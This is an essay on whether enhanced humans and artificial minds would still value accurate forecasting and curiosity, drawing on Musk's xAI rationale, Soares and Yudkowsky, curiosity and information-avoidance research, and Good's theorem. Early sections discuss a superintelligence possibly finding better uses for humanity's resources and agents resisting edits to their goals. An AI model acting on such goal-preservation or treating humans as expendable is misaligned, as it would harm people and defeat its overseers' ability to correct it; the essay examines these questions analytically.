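# Would Enhanced Humans and Artificial Minds Still Value Accurate Prediction and Curiosity?

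## The question and its terms

Writers on the far future often describe humans with better memories, sharper reasoning and far longer lives, or artificial minds that outperform humans at nearly everything. Such minds could differ from present-day people in almost any respect, but writers tend to describe them as still wanting to predict the world correctly and still being curious about it.

Whether that expectation is right depends a lot on what "want" means. A mind could want accurate beliefs only because they help it get something else, and it could investigate the world thoroughly without any love of finding things out. An upgrade here means any change that raises a mind's abilities, whoever makes it and whether or not it also alters motives. Such a change might preserve one of these wants and remove another.

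### Who makes the assumption

Transhumanism is the movement that favours using technology to extend human abilities and lifespans beyond their present limits. Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* describes the *Principles of Extropy* as the movement's first comprehensive and explicit statement. In the 2003 version, the philosopher Max More lists seven principles, including rational thinking and perpetual progress. The latter includes "valuing the perpetual pursuit of knowledge and understanding". More regards present humans as a transitional stage towards a posthuman future, and he intends the principles to endure.

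More is stating ideals, not making a forecast, and he invites readers to reject or modify any of them. But the programme he recommends includes emotional and psychological refinement and even fundamental alterations in human nature. Curiosity is part of human nature, so someone who followed his advice could alter a motive that he lists as lasting. He does argue that people who want to transform themselves must examine their current beliefs critically. That gives them a reason to think clearly during the transformation, but it doesn't establish whether they would still enjoy inquiry afterwards.

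The best-known version of the assumption about machines comes from Elon Musk. *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023) reported that when he announced his AI company xAI in July 2023, its mission was to "understand the true nature of the universe". Musk also thought this goal was safe. That same month, he said that a "maximally curious, maximally truthful" AI was probably the safest approach, because a superintelligence (a mind far more capable than a human's) would find humanity much more interesting than its absence (Fortune, 2023). He thought people were probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system put together.

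By 2026 Musk had added steps to the argument. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the businessman John Collison, he reasoned that a mind must exist and be curious to understand the universe, so a mind with that mission would want intelligence to last and spread. He argued that it must also seek the truth rigorously, because it cannot understand the universe if it is deluded. And if it is curious about everything, it will be curious about where humanity is going and will want humanity to continue. SpaceX, which took over xAI early that year, has kept the language. TechRepublic's *Historic SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Starlink, AI, and Mars Ambitions* quotes the phrase about the true nature of the universe from the company's stock-market filing, and ChainCatcher reports that SpaceX describes Grok, xAI's model, as an AI designed to seek the truth.

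Patel objected that Soviet physicists and physicists in Nazi Germany discovered new physics, so a mind can be rigorous about nature and still have aims that nobody else would want it to pursue. He also asked why an AI would decide that humans were the most interesting thing to make out of the available atoms. Musk answered that wiping out humanity would only slightly increase the number of near-identical robots, while losing all the information associated with humans. He also acknowledged that he was talking about probabilities and that an AI might not stick to its mission.

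Nate Soares, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, responds to this line of thought in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. He argues that keeping humans around is not the most effective or efficient way to satisfy a curiosity drive. If he is right, a machine could be as curious as Musk hopes and still have better uses for the resources humans take up.

That dispute is about what a curious mind would do with us, and it assumes that the mind is curious. Musk has two different kinds of reasons for expecting this. He defends truth-seeking by pointing out that a rocket blows up if its designer has made an error, which makes truth a means to something else. He defends the survival of humanity by appealing to what a curious mind would find interesting, which requires a mind that wants to find things out whether or not they are useful.

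### Final and instrumental value

Philosophers say that a thing has final value for someone who wants it for its own sake, and instrumental value for someone who wants it because it helps to get something else. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, an essay from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives opening a car door as an example of instrumental value. People open car doors so that they can get in and drive somewhere, perhaps to buy groceries. It would be very odd to want a drug that made opening a car door delightful. The drug would not make anyone better at shopping, and it might make them worse if they kept opening and closing the door instead of getting in.

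A rough test for telling the two apart is to imagine that the further benefit arrives by itself. If the groceries turn up in the kitchen, you no longer want to open the car door. But you probably still want to see a friend who can no longer do you any favours. People want many things both for their own sake and for a further benefit. A retired sailor may check the forecast because he is going out in the boat, then read about storms on Jupiter because he likes knowing about storms.

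Applied to beliefs, the test separates minds that would look alike most of the time. Whatever their other goals, anyone who wants a rocket to fly has a reason to hold correct beliefs about fuel, metal and anything else that might affect the rocket. That may cover a great many facts, but a mind that gives knowledge final value also has a reason to learn facts that serve no other goal. So when somebody predicts that upgraded minds will "value truth", we can find out what they mean by asking whether those minds would care about questions whose answers were no use to them.

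### Predictive accuracy and calibration

At the launch of xAI, according to a transcript on Readwise, Musk described truth-seeking as trying to minimise the error between what you think is true and what is actually true. This is clear for a belief that is simply right or wrong. But most useful beliefs come in degrees, and it is less obvious what counts as error when somebody gives rain a 70% chance and it stays dry.

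A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each stated probability once the outcome is known. In this report, predictive accuracy means how closely a mind's stated probabilities match what happens, as measured by such a rule. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is probably the simplest. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of a 0.7 probability of rain scores 0.3² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry.

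Now take events that happen 70% of the time. A forecaster who gives each of them a probability of 0.7 can expect to lose

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

per forecast. Any other number does worse. For a forecast p, the expected loss is 0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p², and a little algebra turns this into 0.21 + (p − 0.7)². The second term is zero when p is 0.7 and positive everywhere else. Someone who inflates the forecast to 0.9 can expect to lose 0.25, and so can someone who retreats to 0.5. Claiming certainty costs 0.30. The rule therefore rewards a forecaster for stating the probability that he or she actually believes, and this is what makes it a reasonable way of spelling out "wanting to predict accurately": a mind that wants a low Brier score has no reason to exaggerate its confidence or to hide it.

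Calibration is a related but weaker property. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A forecaster can achieve this without knowing much. Suppose it rains on 70% of the days in some town. A forecaster who announces 70% every morning, without checking the weather, is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.21. A colleague who studies the clouds announces 90% on half of the days and 50% on the other half, and it rains on 90% and 50% of those days respectively. She is equally well calibrated, but her average score is better, at 0.17, because she can tell which days are more likely to be rainy. A mind could therefore stay calibrated through an upgrade but lose interest in the evidence that distinguishes one case from another, which would make its probabilities less informative.

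None of this explains why a mind would want a good score. A forecaster paid according to their Brier score, for example, may care only about the money.

### What curiosity aims at

Researchers often define curiosity as an intrinsic desire to know. In *Natural curiosity*, a survey of the research, the philosopher Jennifer Nagel (2023) explains that on this definition, curious creatures in some sense want knowledge for its own sake, and not only because it helps them get rewards such as food. Curiosity is therefore a motive. It usually goes with information-seeking behaviour, such as investigating, testing and exploring, but a creature can seek information for any number of reasons.

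The two are hard to tell apart from the outside, but not impossible. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne argued in 1966 that animals explore and play too early in life to have learned the habit by associating it with food or other basic needs, and that they sometimes attend to something new even when doing so is dangerous, or when they are hungry or thirsty. Nagel collects several relevant experiments. Rats that had gone 24 hours without food returned to a cage with food in the open and fresh bedding on the floor, and explored the bedding before they ate. Octopuses touched food more when they were hungry, but handled plastic toys equally often whether they were hungry or full. Rhesus monkeys worked at a mechanical puzzle with six catches until they could open it reliably, although they could see from the start that there was nothing edible inside. These experiments are decent evidence for a drive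 that operates separately from immediate hunger, but they are not evidence that a rat considers knowledge worth having.

Researchers also disagree about what curiosity is a desire for. Some say knowledge, others say information, and some use both words without explaining how they relate. Berlyne held that animals have perceptual curiosity, which aims at stimulation that carries information, and that only humans also have epistemic curiosity, which aims at knowledge. The philosopher Peter Carruthers has argued that an animal cannot desire knowledge if it cannot think about knowledge as a mental state.

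Nagel argues that curiosity aims at gains in knowledge rather than at raw information, using an example from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. An agent watches a television that shows random white noise. In the technical sense of information theory, the screen is extremely rich in information, because each arrangement of pixels is one of a vast number of possible arrangements and can't be predicted from earlier ones. An agent driven towards raw information would find the static endlessly fascinating, but it is boring, which Schmidhuber explains by the lack of any pattern to learn. Nagel concludes that curiosity works through an appetite for surprise. An animal can have this appetite without a concept of knowledge, as long as it can feel surprise, which makes Carruthers's worry much less serious.

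She grants that the static does not refute people who talk about information, but they must specify which information they mean. Anyone designing a mind must do the same, since a machine rewarded for raw information might have good reason to keep watching the static. Here, curiosity can mean the motive to find things out for its own sake, a definition that does not decide between the two accounts of what curiosity aims at.

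### Soares's three senses

Even after we separate the motive from the behaviour, "curiosity" is too broad a term. Soares complains that people conflate three things: a set of behaviours useful for figuring out the world, a drive that evolution used to produce those behaviours in humans, and something humans care about for its own sake, as part of what makes life worth living.

The behaviours include noticing one's own surprise or confusion and attending to it until an explanation turns up. Soares thinks that an AI would probably need to do this in order to achieve anything difficult. What he denies is that the rest follows. "The AI must do what curiosity makes humans do" does not entail "the AI will care about curiosity as an end", and the step from one to the other is invalid even if, for some particular AI, the conclusion happens to be true. (He suspects that it is false.)

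Yudkowsky and Soares divide human curiosity further into separate reactions. People feel an impulse to investigate, enjoy following it, and approve of that enjoyment. They may even feel some kinship with a raccoon they see fiddling with a sealed container in the trash. Each of these reactions depends on different machinery in the brain. Because humans have all of this machinery, they tend to assume that the reactions always occur together. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a machine could do the useful work of curiosity by calculating what is worth learning.

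Musk's claim that a mind has to be curious to understand the universe is plausible as a claim about behaviour, but his hope for humanity needs an AI that values discovery for itself. He proposes to make understanding the universe the AI's mission. If the AI really adopted that mission as a final goal, it would want knowledge for its own sake. This depends on whether developers could instil such a goal and whether it would last as the AI grew more capable. Whether curiosity would last is also a question for a human who starts out curious and then undergoes a long series of enhancements.

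### Four routes of change

An upgrade could alter these motives in at least four ways.

Self-modification is a change that a mind makes to its own abilities, decision rules or goals. A person with the right technology could increase their curiosity this way, or remove it if it distracted them from work. Many agents would have a reason to refuse edits to their goals, because their future selves would act on the edited goals. They would have less reason to protect a motive that serves only as a means to those goals.

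Reflection can change a motive without any engineering. A person who thinks hard about why she collects facts may become more committed to it, or may decide that it was vanity. More calls on people to choose their values reflectively, which involves this kind of scrutiny, and there is no guarantee that they will still love knowledge afterward.

Values can change unintentionally. An enhancement to concentration might dull the response to novelty as a side effect. Small errors could build up over a very long life, or over many rounds of copying and revision, until the mind held values it never chose and might not have approved of.

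Finally, training or selection from outside can shape a mind regardless of its preferences. Developers reward some AI behaviours and not others, and competition removes minds that put too much effort into unproductive pursuits. In a comment on Soares's essay, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that curiosity emerges from training only if the environment is novel enough to make investigation worthwhile but not so chaotic that nothing learned is useful. The agent must also be able to remember what it finds and live long enough for the benefits of learning to outweigh the effort. Another commenter objects that this argument leaves out how a mind becomes highly capable in the first place, since a curiosity drive is a very effective supplement to the rewards that an AI learns from. The objection has some force, but it is a stronger reason to expect a curiosity drive during learning than to expect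 the drive to persist afterwards.

There may be no single answer to whether enhanced humans and artificial minds would still value accurate prediction and curiosity. A mind that depends on good forecasts could resist every deliberate edit that would make it less accurate, yet still become miscalibrated through training that rewards confident answers. A person could endorse curiosity on reflection and still lose it through an unnoticed side effect, or could keep investigating out of habit for centuries after ceasing to enjoy it.

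## When people seek knowledge and when they avoid it

A person who upgraded their memory or reasoning would start with the motives they already had. People will put up with boredom, expense and even pain to find things out. They also turn down information that is free, easy to understand and obviously important to them.

Neither seeking useless facts nor avoiding free information fits the usual economic account of information, which Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) describe in *Information Avoidance* before reviewing the exceptions. On that account, information is valuable only if it leads to better decisions. A useless fact would be worth nothing, and nobody would have a reason to refuse free information unless ignorance gave them a strategic advantage.

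### Information gaps

Loewenstein (1994) proposed the most influential psychological theory of curiosity in *The psychology of curiosity*. He argued that curiosity is a feeling of deprivation that arises when people notice a gap in their knowledge or understanding. He wanted to explain why curiosity can be so intense yet pass so quickly, why people act on it impulsively, and why the answer so often disappoints them.

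The gap is between what someone knows and what they want to know, and learning changes both. Someone who has never heard of a particular war has no questions about it, but after watching half a documentary they may badly want to know who won. A historian who has studied the war for thirty years may not be curious about it, because she already knows most of what she wants to know. So curiosity, at least about a single subject, rises when people learn a little and falls once they know a lot.

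A mind with vastly more knowledge might still be curious, since each answer can reveal a new gap. But if curiosity is a kind of deprivation, it can be ended either by getting the information or by no longer wanting it. People can't easily make themselves stop wanting information, but an enhanced human might be able to.

Some evidence suggests that curiosity is unpleasant. In the experiments reported in *Uncertainty increases curiosity, but decreases happiness*, participants saw lotteries whose gains and losses were more or less uncertain. One group rated how happy they were that each lottery would be played, and another rated how curious they were about the outcome. Greater uncertainty made people more curious but less happy.

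### Paying for trivia

The information-gap theory predicts that people will be most curious when they know something but not enough. Kang, Hsu and colleagues, in *The Wick in the Candle of Learning* (2009), tested this with 40 trivia questions. Nineteen Caltech students lay in a brain scanner and silently guessed the answer to each question. They rated their curiosity from 1 to 7 and their confidence in the guess from 0 to 100%. The researchers fitted this curve to the ratings:

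curiosity = −0.49 − 0.39P + 4.77P(1 − P)

Here P is the student's confidence in a guess, and curiosity is measured in standard deviations from the student's own average. The curve peaks at about 0.5 when confidence is about 46%. It falls to about −0.5 when the student has no confidence and to −0.88 when the student is certain.

This is what the theory predicts, but P(1 − P) measures uncertainty about whether the guess is right. Most people asked to name a Byzantine admiral would be nearly certain that their guess was wrong, yet have no idea what the right answer was. *Curiosity or savouring?* used lotteries instead of trivia, which let the researchers set the uncertainty, and found that curiosity rose steadily with uncertainty. The paper suggests that people in the trivia experiments may not have cared about the topics they knew least about. If so, a mind does not need to know a little about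 a subject before it can be curious about it, provided it cares about the outcome.

Kang and colleagues also found that questions that aroused more curiosity produced more activity in the left caudate, a brain region that responds to anticipated rewards. They accepted that the scans could not rule out other explanations, such as greater attention, so they ran a further experiment in which students had to spend tokens or time to see answers. Ten students received 25 tokens for 50 questions and had to use one token per answer, so seeing one answer meant giving up another. For twenty other students, the answer appeared after a random delay of 5 to 25 seconds, and they could skip to the next question instead of waiting. Curiosity strongly predicted whether students would spend a token or wait for an answer. The correlation was significant for 28 of the 30 students, and a one-standard-deviation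 increase in curiosity went with an extra 3.7 seconds of waiting.

This was hardly a great sacrifice, since the tokens had no cash value. The experiment shows that students preferred some useless answers to others, but not how much they would give up to get them. The students also attended an extremely selective science university. However, in an experiment by Eliaz and Schotter, which Golman and colleagues describe, participants were willing to pay to find out which state of the world they were in, even though the same option was best in every state.

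In a separate experiment, Kang and colleagues asked sixteen students to answer the trivia questions and, without warning, invited them to return 11 to 16 days later. For questions they had first guessed wrong, the twelve who came back remembered the right answer better if they had been curious about it. Curiosity about useless facts may therefore exercise an ability that is useful elsewhere, even if the curious person isn't aiming for that.

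### Curiosity that hurts

Hsee and Ruan (2016), in *The Pandora Effect*, argue that curious people will act to resolve uncertainty even when they expect it to have bad consequences. They began with a waiting room and some novelty pens. The Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes* describes the set-up. The researchers told 54 students that the pens were left over from another experiment and that they could click them to pass the time. Some of the pens gave an electric shock, of 60 volts according to Pacific Standard's *Aren't You Dying to Know What This Story Is About?*

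Half of the students saw five pens with red stickers that would shock them and five with green stickers that would not. They clicked about three of the ten, on average. The other half saw ten pens with yellow stickers and knew only that some had batteries. They clicked about five.

A second study, described in Scientific American's *Why People Try Repulsive Things*, tested whether students simply wanted to try a pen of each kind, which takes more clicks if you can't tell them apart. Each participant had ten red pens that gave a shock, ten green pens that were harmless, and ten yellow pens that could be either. Anyone who just wanted to try both kinds could click one red pen and one green pen, then stop. Instead, participants clicked 42% of the yellow pens and only 14% of the pens whose effects they knew.

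A third study replaced the shocks with sounds. Students saw 48 buttons on a screen, each of which played either running water or fingernails on a chalkboard. They clicked about 39 buttons when most labels were question marks, but only about 28 when most labels identified the sound. Students who saw mostly question marks were also less happy afterwards, which suggests that satisfying their curiosity did not make up for the unpleasant noise.

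These are good examples of people seeking information with no further goal, but they are weaker evidence that people value knowledge on reflection. In an online study, people could click on obscured pictures to reveal unpleasant insects. When they first had to predict how they would feel about their choice, they clicked on fewer pictures and felt happier. An upgrade that made people better at predicting the results of their curiosity might likewise lead them to act on it less often.

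The appeal of uncertain shocks may also depend on the situation. In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, participants could choose no shock, a mild shock, a strong shock, or a shock of random strength, and they showed no clear preference for any type. But a large majority tried all of them, and many said they had been curious.

### Choosing not to know

The pens could hurt for a moment, but people behave very differently when the information would stay with them. *Cassandra's Regret* (Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero, 2017) studied deliberate ignorance, defined as choosing not to know the answer to a question that matters to you, even when the answer is free. Interviewers asked 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain, in person, about ten events. Both were quota samples selected to resemble the national populations. The German answers were as follows.

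| Question | Would not want to know | Would want to know |
|---|---:|---:|
| When your partner will die | 89.5% | 4.0% |
| What your partner will die of | 90.4% | 4.5% |
| When you will die | 87.7% | 4.2% |
| What you will die of | 87.3% | 6.3% |
| Whether your new marriage will end in divorce | 86.5% | 13.5% |
| The result of a football match you have recorded | 76.9% | 23.1% |
| What you are getting for Christmas | 59.6% | 6.8% |
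| Whether there is life after death | 56.9% | 43.1% |
| Whether an expensive sapphire is genuine | 48.6% | 51.4% |
| The sex of your unborn child | 40.3% | 43.4% |

The remaining people were uncertain or, on the question about the child, left the decision to their partner. The Spanish results were similar overall. Only 1.1% of Germans and 0.6% of Spaniards wanted to know the answer to every question.

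That last figure is weaker evidence against human curiosity than it sounds, because Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero chose events that seemed likely to make people prefer ignorance. They left out questions such as next week's lottery numbers, where knowing has only advantages. The sapphire is also a dubious case. The test would cost 50 euros and the buyer could not return the stone, so somebody who declined might merely want to save the money.

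Still, learning the date of your death is free in this thought experiment, and the date would be extremely useful. You could use it to decide how much to save and how soon to see your friends. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero explain the refusals with a theory of anticipated regret. They value each possible answer by how much better or worse the person would feel knowing it than not knowing it. In their theory, people avoid the choice that could lead to the largest regret.

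Suppose a 50-year-old assigns −50 to learning that she will die early, 0 to learning that she will have an average lifespan, and +20 to learning that she will live to a great age. She doesn't ask, because asking risks a regret of 50, while not asking means missing out on 20 at most.

This rule ignores how likely each answer is. If she thought she had a 5% chance of an early death and a 40% chance of a very long life, the expected value of knowing would be 0.05 × (−50) + 0.40 × 20 = 5.5, and she should want the answer. An upgrade that led her to weigh outcomes by their probabilities could therefore make her less inclined to avoid the answer, unless she dreaded an early death enough to make the expected value negative.

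The theory also predicts that people who dislike risk will more often choose ignorance. In the pooled samples, on all ten questions, people who were risk-averse about gains were more likely to refuse knowledge, but the average difference was only 4 percentage points. This is consistent with regret being part of the explanation, but other factors could matter a great deal.

Fear does not explain every refusal to know. People who don't want to know their Christmas presents in advance, for example, generally want to keep the suspense and surprise. People's answers to the questions about death were closely correlated, but their willingness to know about one pleasant event barely predicted their willingness to know about another. People do not seem to have a single general desire for knowledge that is strong in some and weak in others.

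### Ignorance with money and health at stake

It is easy to say that you would refuse a prophecy, but Golman and colleagues collect cases in which people actually avoid information, even when doing so harms them. They count someone as actively avoiding information only if that person knows it is available and would refuse it even if it were free.

In one experiment, participants could learn the results of herpes tests. Five percent gave up $10 to avoid the result for one type of the virus, and 16% did so for the type that most of them considered more serious. In a survey of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV, 18% of those who had been tested never went back for the result. Of those, 23% said they were afraid of it, or about 4% of everyone tested. These proportions are much smaller than those in the prophecy survey, which is not surprising because people can usually act on medical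 test results.

People who receive information can still avoid its implications by ignoring it, forgetting it or interpreting it in their own favor. Babcock and colleagues gave negotiators the materials for a legal case and paid them for accurately predicting the judge's decision. Those who learned which side they were on before reading the case made far more biased predictions than those who learned it afterwards, and they were more likely to end up in a costly deadlock. Paying them for accuracy and giving them a further incentive to settle did not eliminate the bias.

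Eil and Rao found a similar asymmetry when participants took an intelligence test or had others rate their attractiveness. Participants who received encouraging early feedback raised their estimates of themselves, but those who received discouraging feedback did not lower theirs as much, even though the researchers again paid for accuracy. Some of the second group also paid to avoid the full results.

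Avoiding information can be sensible. Golman and colleagues give the example of a speaker who won't watch a recording of an earlier talk because it might ruin her confidence just before the next one. But people can be wrong about how bad the news will feel. Smith and colleagues followed patients who had a stoma after bowel surgery. Those with a permanent stoma gradually became about as happy as the general population, while those who might still have it reversed became more miserable. This suggests that living with uncertainty can be harder than adapting to bad news, although the study did not offer anyone a choice between knowing and not knowing.

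*The demand for and avoidance of information* proposes two separate motives that could explain why someone would be curious about a shock pen but not about their own medical results. People want to fill gaps in their knowledge that have caught their attention. They also seek information on subjects they like thinking about and avoid it on subjects they don't, because learning something affects them more than suspecting it. These motives can conflict. An investor may be curious about exactly how much he has lost and still not log in to his account. Investors do log in less often when the market has fallen.

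### When a false belief pays

Golman and colleagues explain much of this behaviour by supposing that people get utility from their beliefs as well as from what happens to them. A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number for how much an agent wants it. With belief-based utility, that number depends partly on what the agent believes, so a comforting belief can be worth having even if it is false.

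In *Optimal Expectations* (2005), the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker built a model on this idea. People in the model enjoy looking forward to good outcomes, so optimism is pleasant, but it also leads them to make worse decisions. Their beliefs balance these two effects.

A simplified illustration, which is not Brunnermeier and Parker's own model, shows why the best balance need not be accuracy. Suppose that a good event has a true probability p and that a mind can set its own belief, q, to whatever it likes. It gets 0.2q of pleasure from the belief and pays a penalty of (q − p)² for being wrong. (This is the extra Brier loss that a forecaster can expect from stating q instead of p.) So it maximises

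0.2q − (q − p)².

The slope of this expression is 0.2 − 2(q − p), which is zero when q = p + 0.1. If the true probability is 0.7, the mind chooses to believe 0.8. The exaggeration brings 0.02 of extra pleasure and costs 0.01, so the mind is better off than if it had been accurate. (If p is above 0.9, the mind simply becomes certain, because a probability can't exceed 1.)

Raising the stakes reduces the exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it. If we multiply the penalty by ten, the mind exaggerates by 0.01 instead of 0.1. It still prefers a false belief because the pleasure grows in proportion to the exaggeration, while the penalty grows with its square and so is almost zero when the exaggeration is tiny.

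It is hard to choose an optimistic belief if you must first know the truth. A person who knows that the chance of a good outcome is 0.7 may find it impossible to believe that it is 0.8, so it is easier never to find out. Golman and colleagues describe people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder, who have not taken the genetic test. They make similar life decisions to people who have tested negative, and very different ones from people who have tested positive. Their optimism seems to depend on not knowing the result. A mind that could edit its beliefs directly, and then forget having done so, would not need to avoid the test to stay optimistic.

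### The experience machine

People who prefer a comforting false belief about one thing may still reject a life made up of such beliefs. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you wanted while you floated in a tank, believing they were real. He thought people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to actually do things and to be in contact with reality.

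The refusals may instead reflect status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever situation you are already in. Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in the machine all along and could either stay or return to their real lives. When he told them nothing about those lives, they split roughly evenly. When he told them that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, nearly nine in ten chose to stay. Even when he told them that they were really millionaire artists in Monaco, only about half chose to leave.

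In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), Dan Weijers found that more than four-fifths of his participants refused to plug in to an experience machine when they read a scenario close to Nozick's. Another scenario described a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, so that neither option was the status quo. A slight majority thought the machine would be better for him.

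Status quo bias therefore seems to explain many of the original refusals, but it can't explain all of them. Some of De Brigard's students chose reality without knowing what it contained, which meant giving up the only life they could remember. A preference for the familiar would have kept them in the machine. Perhaps they valued contact with reality, or were just curious about who they really were.

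Refusing the machine also doesn't show that someone wants accurate beliefs in general. A person can want a real marriage without wanting to know whether it will end in divorce. Most people in Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero's survey presumably felt this way.

### Age and longer lives

Many imagined enhancements involve living for centuries, so it matters whether curiosity survives ordinary ageing. *The neuroeconomics of epistemic curiosity* describes a broadly similar pattern across life stages, in which uncertainty attracts attention and arouses curiosity. But people of different ages may still differ in how curious they are. Mary Whatley and colleagues compared adults aged 20 to 84 in *Curiosity Across the Adult Lifespan* (2025). Older people described themselves as less curious in general, but from middle age onwards, people reported more curiosity about the answers to particular trivia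 questions.

That is mildly encouraging for anyone who expects a long life to end in boredom. But we can't infer much from it about a life of 500 years, and a comparison between people of different ages can't separate the effects of ageing from differences between generations. Rejuvenation might reverse the general decline if it comes from failing health, but a longer life would make the decline worse if it comes from having already seen most of what interests you.

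Longer lives could also change what people are willing to know. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero predict that people will become more reluctant to learn about a bad event as it gets closer. In their example, a 20-year-old doesn't much mind whether she will die at 65 or 75, so she assigns −10 to the bad answer and +10 to the good one and is indifferent to knowing. She becomes reluctant later, when the bad answer has become much worse. Someone who expects to live a thousand years might therefore be willing to ask when they will die, at least for the first few centuries. But they would also have far more to lose if they were going to die soon.

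### What pulls towards accuracy and what pulls away

People seek accurate beliefs because they are curious, because correct beliefs are useful, and because they have some desire to live in the real world. They can also avoid knowledge out of dread, anticipated regret, hope, enjoyment of suspense, or attachment to beliefs in which they have invested years. An enhanced human would inherit both sets of motives, and greater ability alone would not determine which were stronger.

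Higher intelligence might even help people resist unwelcome knowledge. Golman and colleagues cite work by Kahan and colleagues, who found that beliefs about climate change were most polarised among people with the highest scientific literacy. One explanation is that clever people are better at defending what they already want to believe. Another is that people who reason correctly from different starting points can draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

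People seem more willing to learn something when they can act on it. When Yaniv, Benador and Sagi asked people whether they would take a genetic test, between 33% and 47% said yes if no treatment existed, and between 80% and 93% if one did. Enhanced humans who could cure most diseases would have much less reason to avoid a diagnosis. They might still avoid other information, such as the score of a game they haven't watched yet.

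## Why minds with other goals still need accurate beliefs

People are much more willing to take a genetic test when a treatment exists, because then they can act on the result. A mind with no curiosity, and no beliefs it found comforting, would want information only when it could act on it. Even if its only goal were to cover the Moon in statues, it would still want to know the price of granite and the strength of lunar soil.

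Decision theorists have long held that accurate beliefs help a mind pursue nearly any goal, but that past some point learning more stops helping.

### Good's theorem

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer posed a puzzle about betting on a horse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride him, and another given everything else you know about the race as well. Ayer was criticising the view that probability is a logical relation between a claim and the evidence for it. On that view both probabilities are correct, yet anyone would rather bet using the one based on more evidence, and it is surprisingly hard to explain why.

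The statistician I. J. Good answered him with a three-page note in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. Good showed that an agent never lowers its expected utility by making a free observation before it chooses. (The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities it might produce, weighted by their probabilities.) He assumed that the agent would revise its probabilities by Bayes' rule and then choose whichever act had the highest expected utility. Under Bayes' rule, the new probability of a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E is

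P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

The value of information is the expected gain in the quality of a decision from learning something before deciding. If the agent can choose among acts A₁, A₂ and so on, and the observation has possible results E₁, E₂ and so on, then

value of information = Σₖ P(Eₖ) × maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ) − maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ).

The sum is the value the agent expects to get if it looks. Each term in the sum is the value of the best act given one possible result, multiplied by that result's probability. The term after the minus sign is the value of the best act without looking.

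The difference can't be negative, because an agent that looks can choose a different act for each result or stick with the single act it would have chosen without looking. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximise its citizens' total income after tax. Choosing the best tax regime for each state must do at least as well as choosing one for the whole country, because the best national regime is also available in every state.

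Good's result is about expected outcomes, so an agent that gathers evidence can still end up worse off than one that guesses, for example if a test result is wrong. The expectation also depends on the agent's own probabilities, so an agent whose probabilities are inaccurate enough will misjudge what is worth learning.

Ayer had asked about evidence that people already have, whereas Good's proof is about gathering more. Good replied that consulting what you already know is itself an observation, so it is worth doing as long as it takes negligible effort. That assumption is reasonable for a person at a racetrack, but it might not be for a mind with a thousand years of records to search.

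Others proved similar results before Good. Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published a closely related argument in 1931, and the statistician Leonard Savage proved the theorem independently in 1954. Ramsey's *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a two-page note published sixty years after his death, contains an even earlier version.

### What a test is worth

Suppose an act yields +100 if a hypothesis H is true and −100 if it is false, while doing nothing yields 0. A free test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not H is true.

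A mind that gives H a probability of 0.5 expects nothing from the act, so without the test it can't do better than 0. With the test, it has a 50% chance of a positive result. H then has a probability of 0.8, and the act is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. If the result is negative, the act would be worth −60, so the mind does nothing and gets 0. The test is worth

0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 0 − 0 = 30.

Now suppose the mind is already 99% sure of H. Acting straight away is worth 98. The test will come out positive with a probability of 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.794, which raises the probability of H to 0.9975. Otherwise it will come out negative, which lowers the probability to about 0.96. But at 0.96 the act is still worth about 92, so the mind acts whatever the result. On average it gets

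0.794 × 99.5 + 0.206 × 92.2 = 98,

which is what it would have got without the test. The test is worth nothing.

Ramsey's way of seeing this is to plot the value of the mind's best choice against the probability of H. In this example, the graph is flat at 0 until the probability reaches 0.5, then rises in a straight line to 100. A test replaces the current probability with one of two new ones, whose weighted average equals the current one. If the new probabilities fall on either side of the bend, as 0.2 and 0.8 do, the average value goes up. If both fall on the same straight stretch, as 0.96 and 0.9975 do, it stays the same. The value of this test falls from 30 at a probability of 0.5 to 10 at 0.7, and reaches zero at 0.8.

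So a mind that values accuracy only as a means to other goals gains nothing from a question once the answer can't change its decisions. At 99%, it would have no reason to refuse a free test, but it would not pay for one. A mind that wanted accuracy for its own sake would still gain a little from the test, because its expected Brier penalty would fall from 0.0099 to about 0.0097.

A practical mind can have reason to keep investigating even after it feels confident. If acting on a false H lost it 5,000 instead of 100, the same test would be worth about 20 to a mind that was 99% sure, because a negative result would now stop it from acting. A better test can also make an old question worth checking again. With the original stakes, a test that was never wrong would still be worth 1 at 99%. And one fact can affect thousands of decisions, some of which the mind can't foresee. A powerful mind with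 a large project would therefore have good reasons to check many things that people never bother with. But it would have no reason to look up the name of a Byzantine admiral unless it thought the name might be useful.

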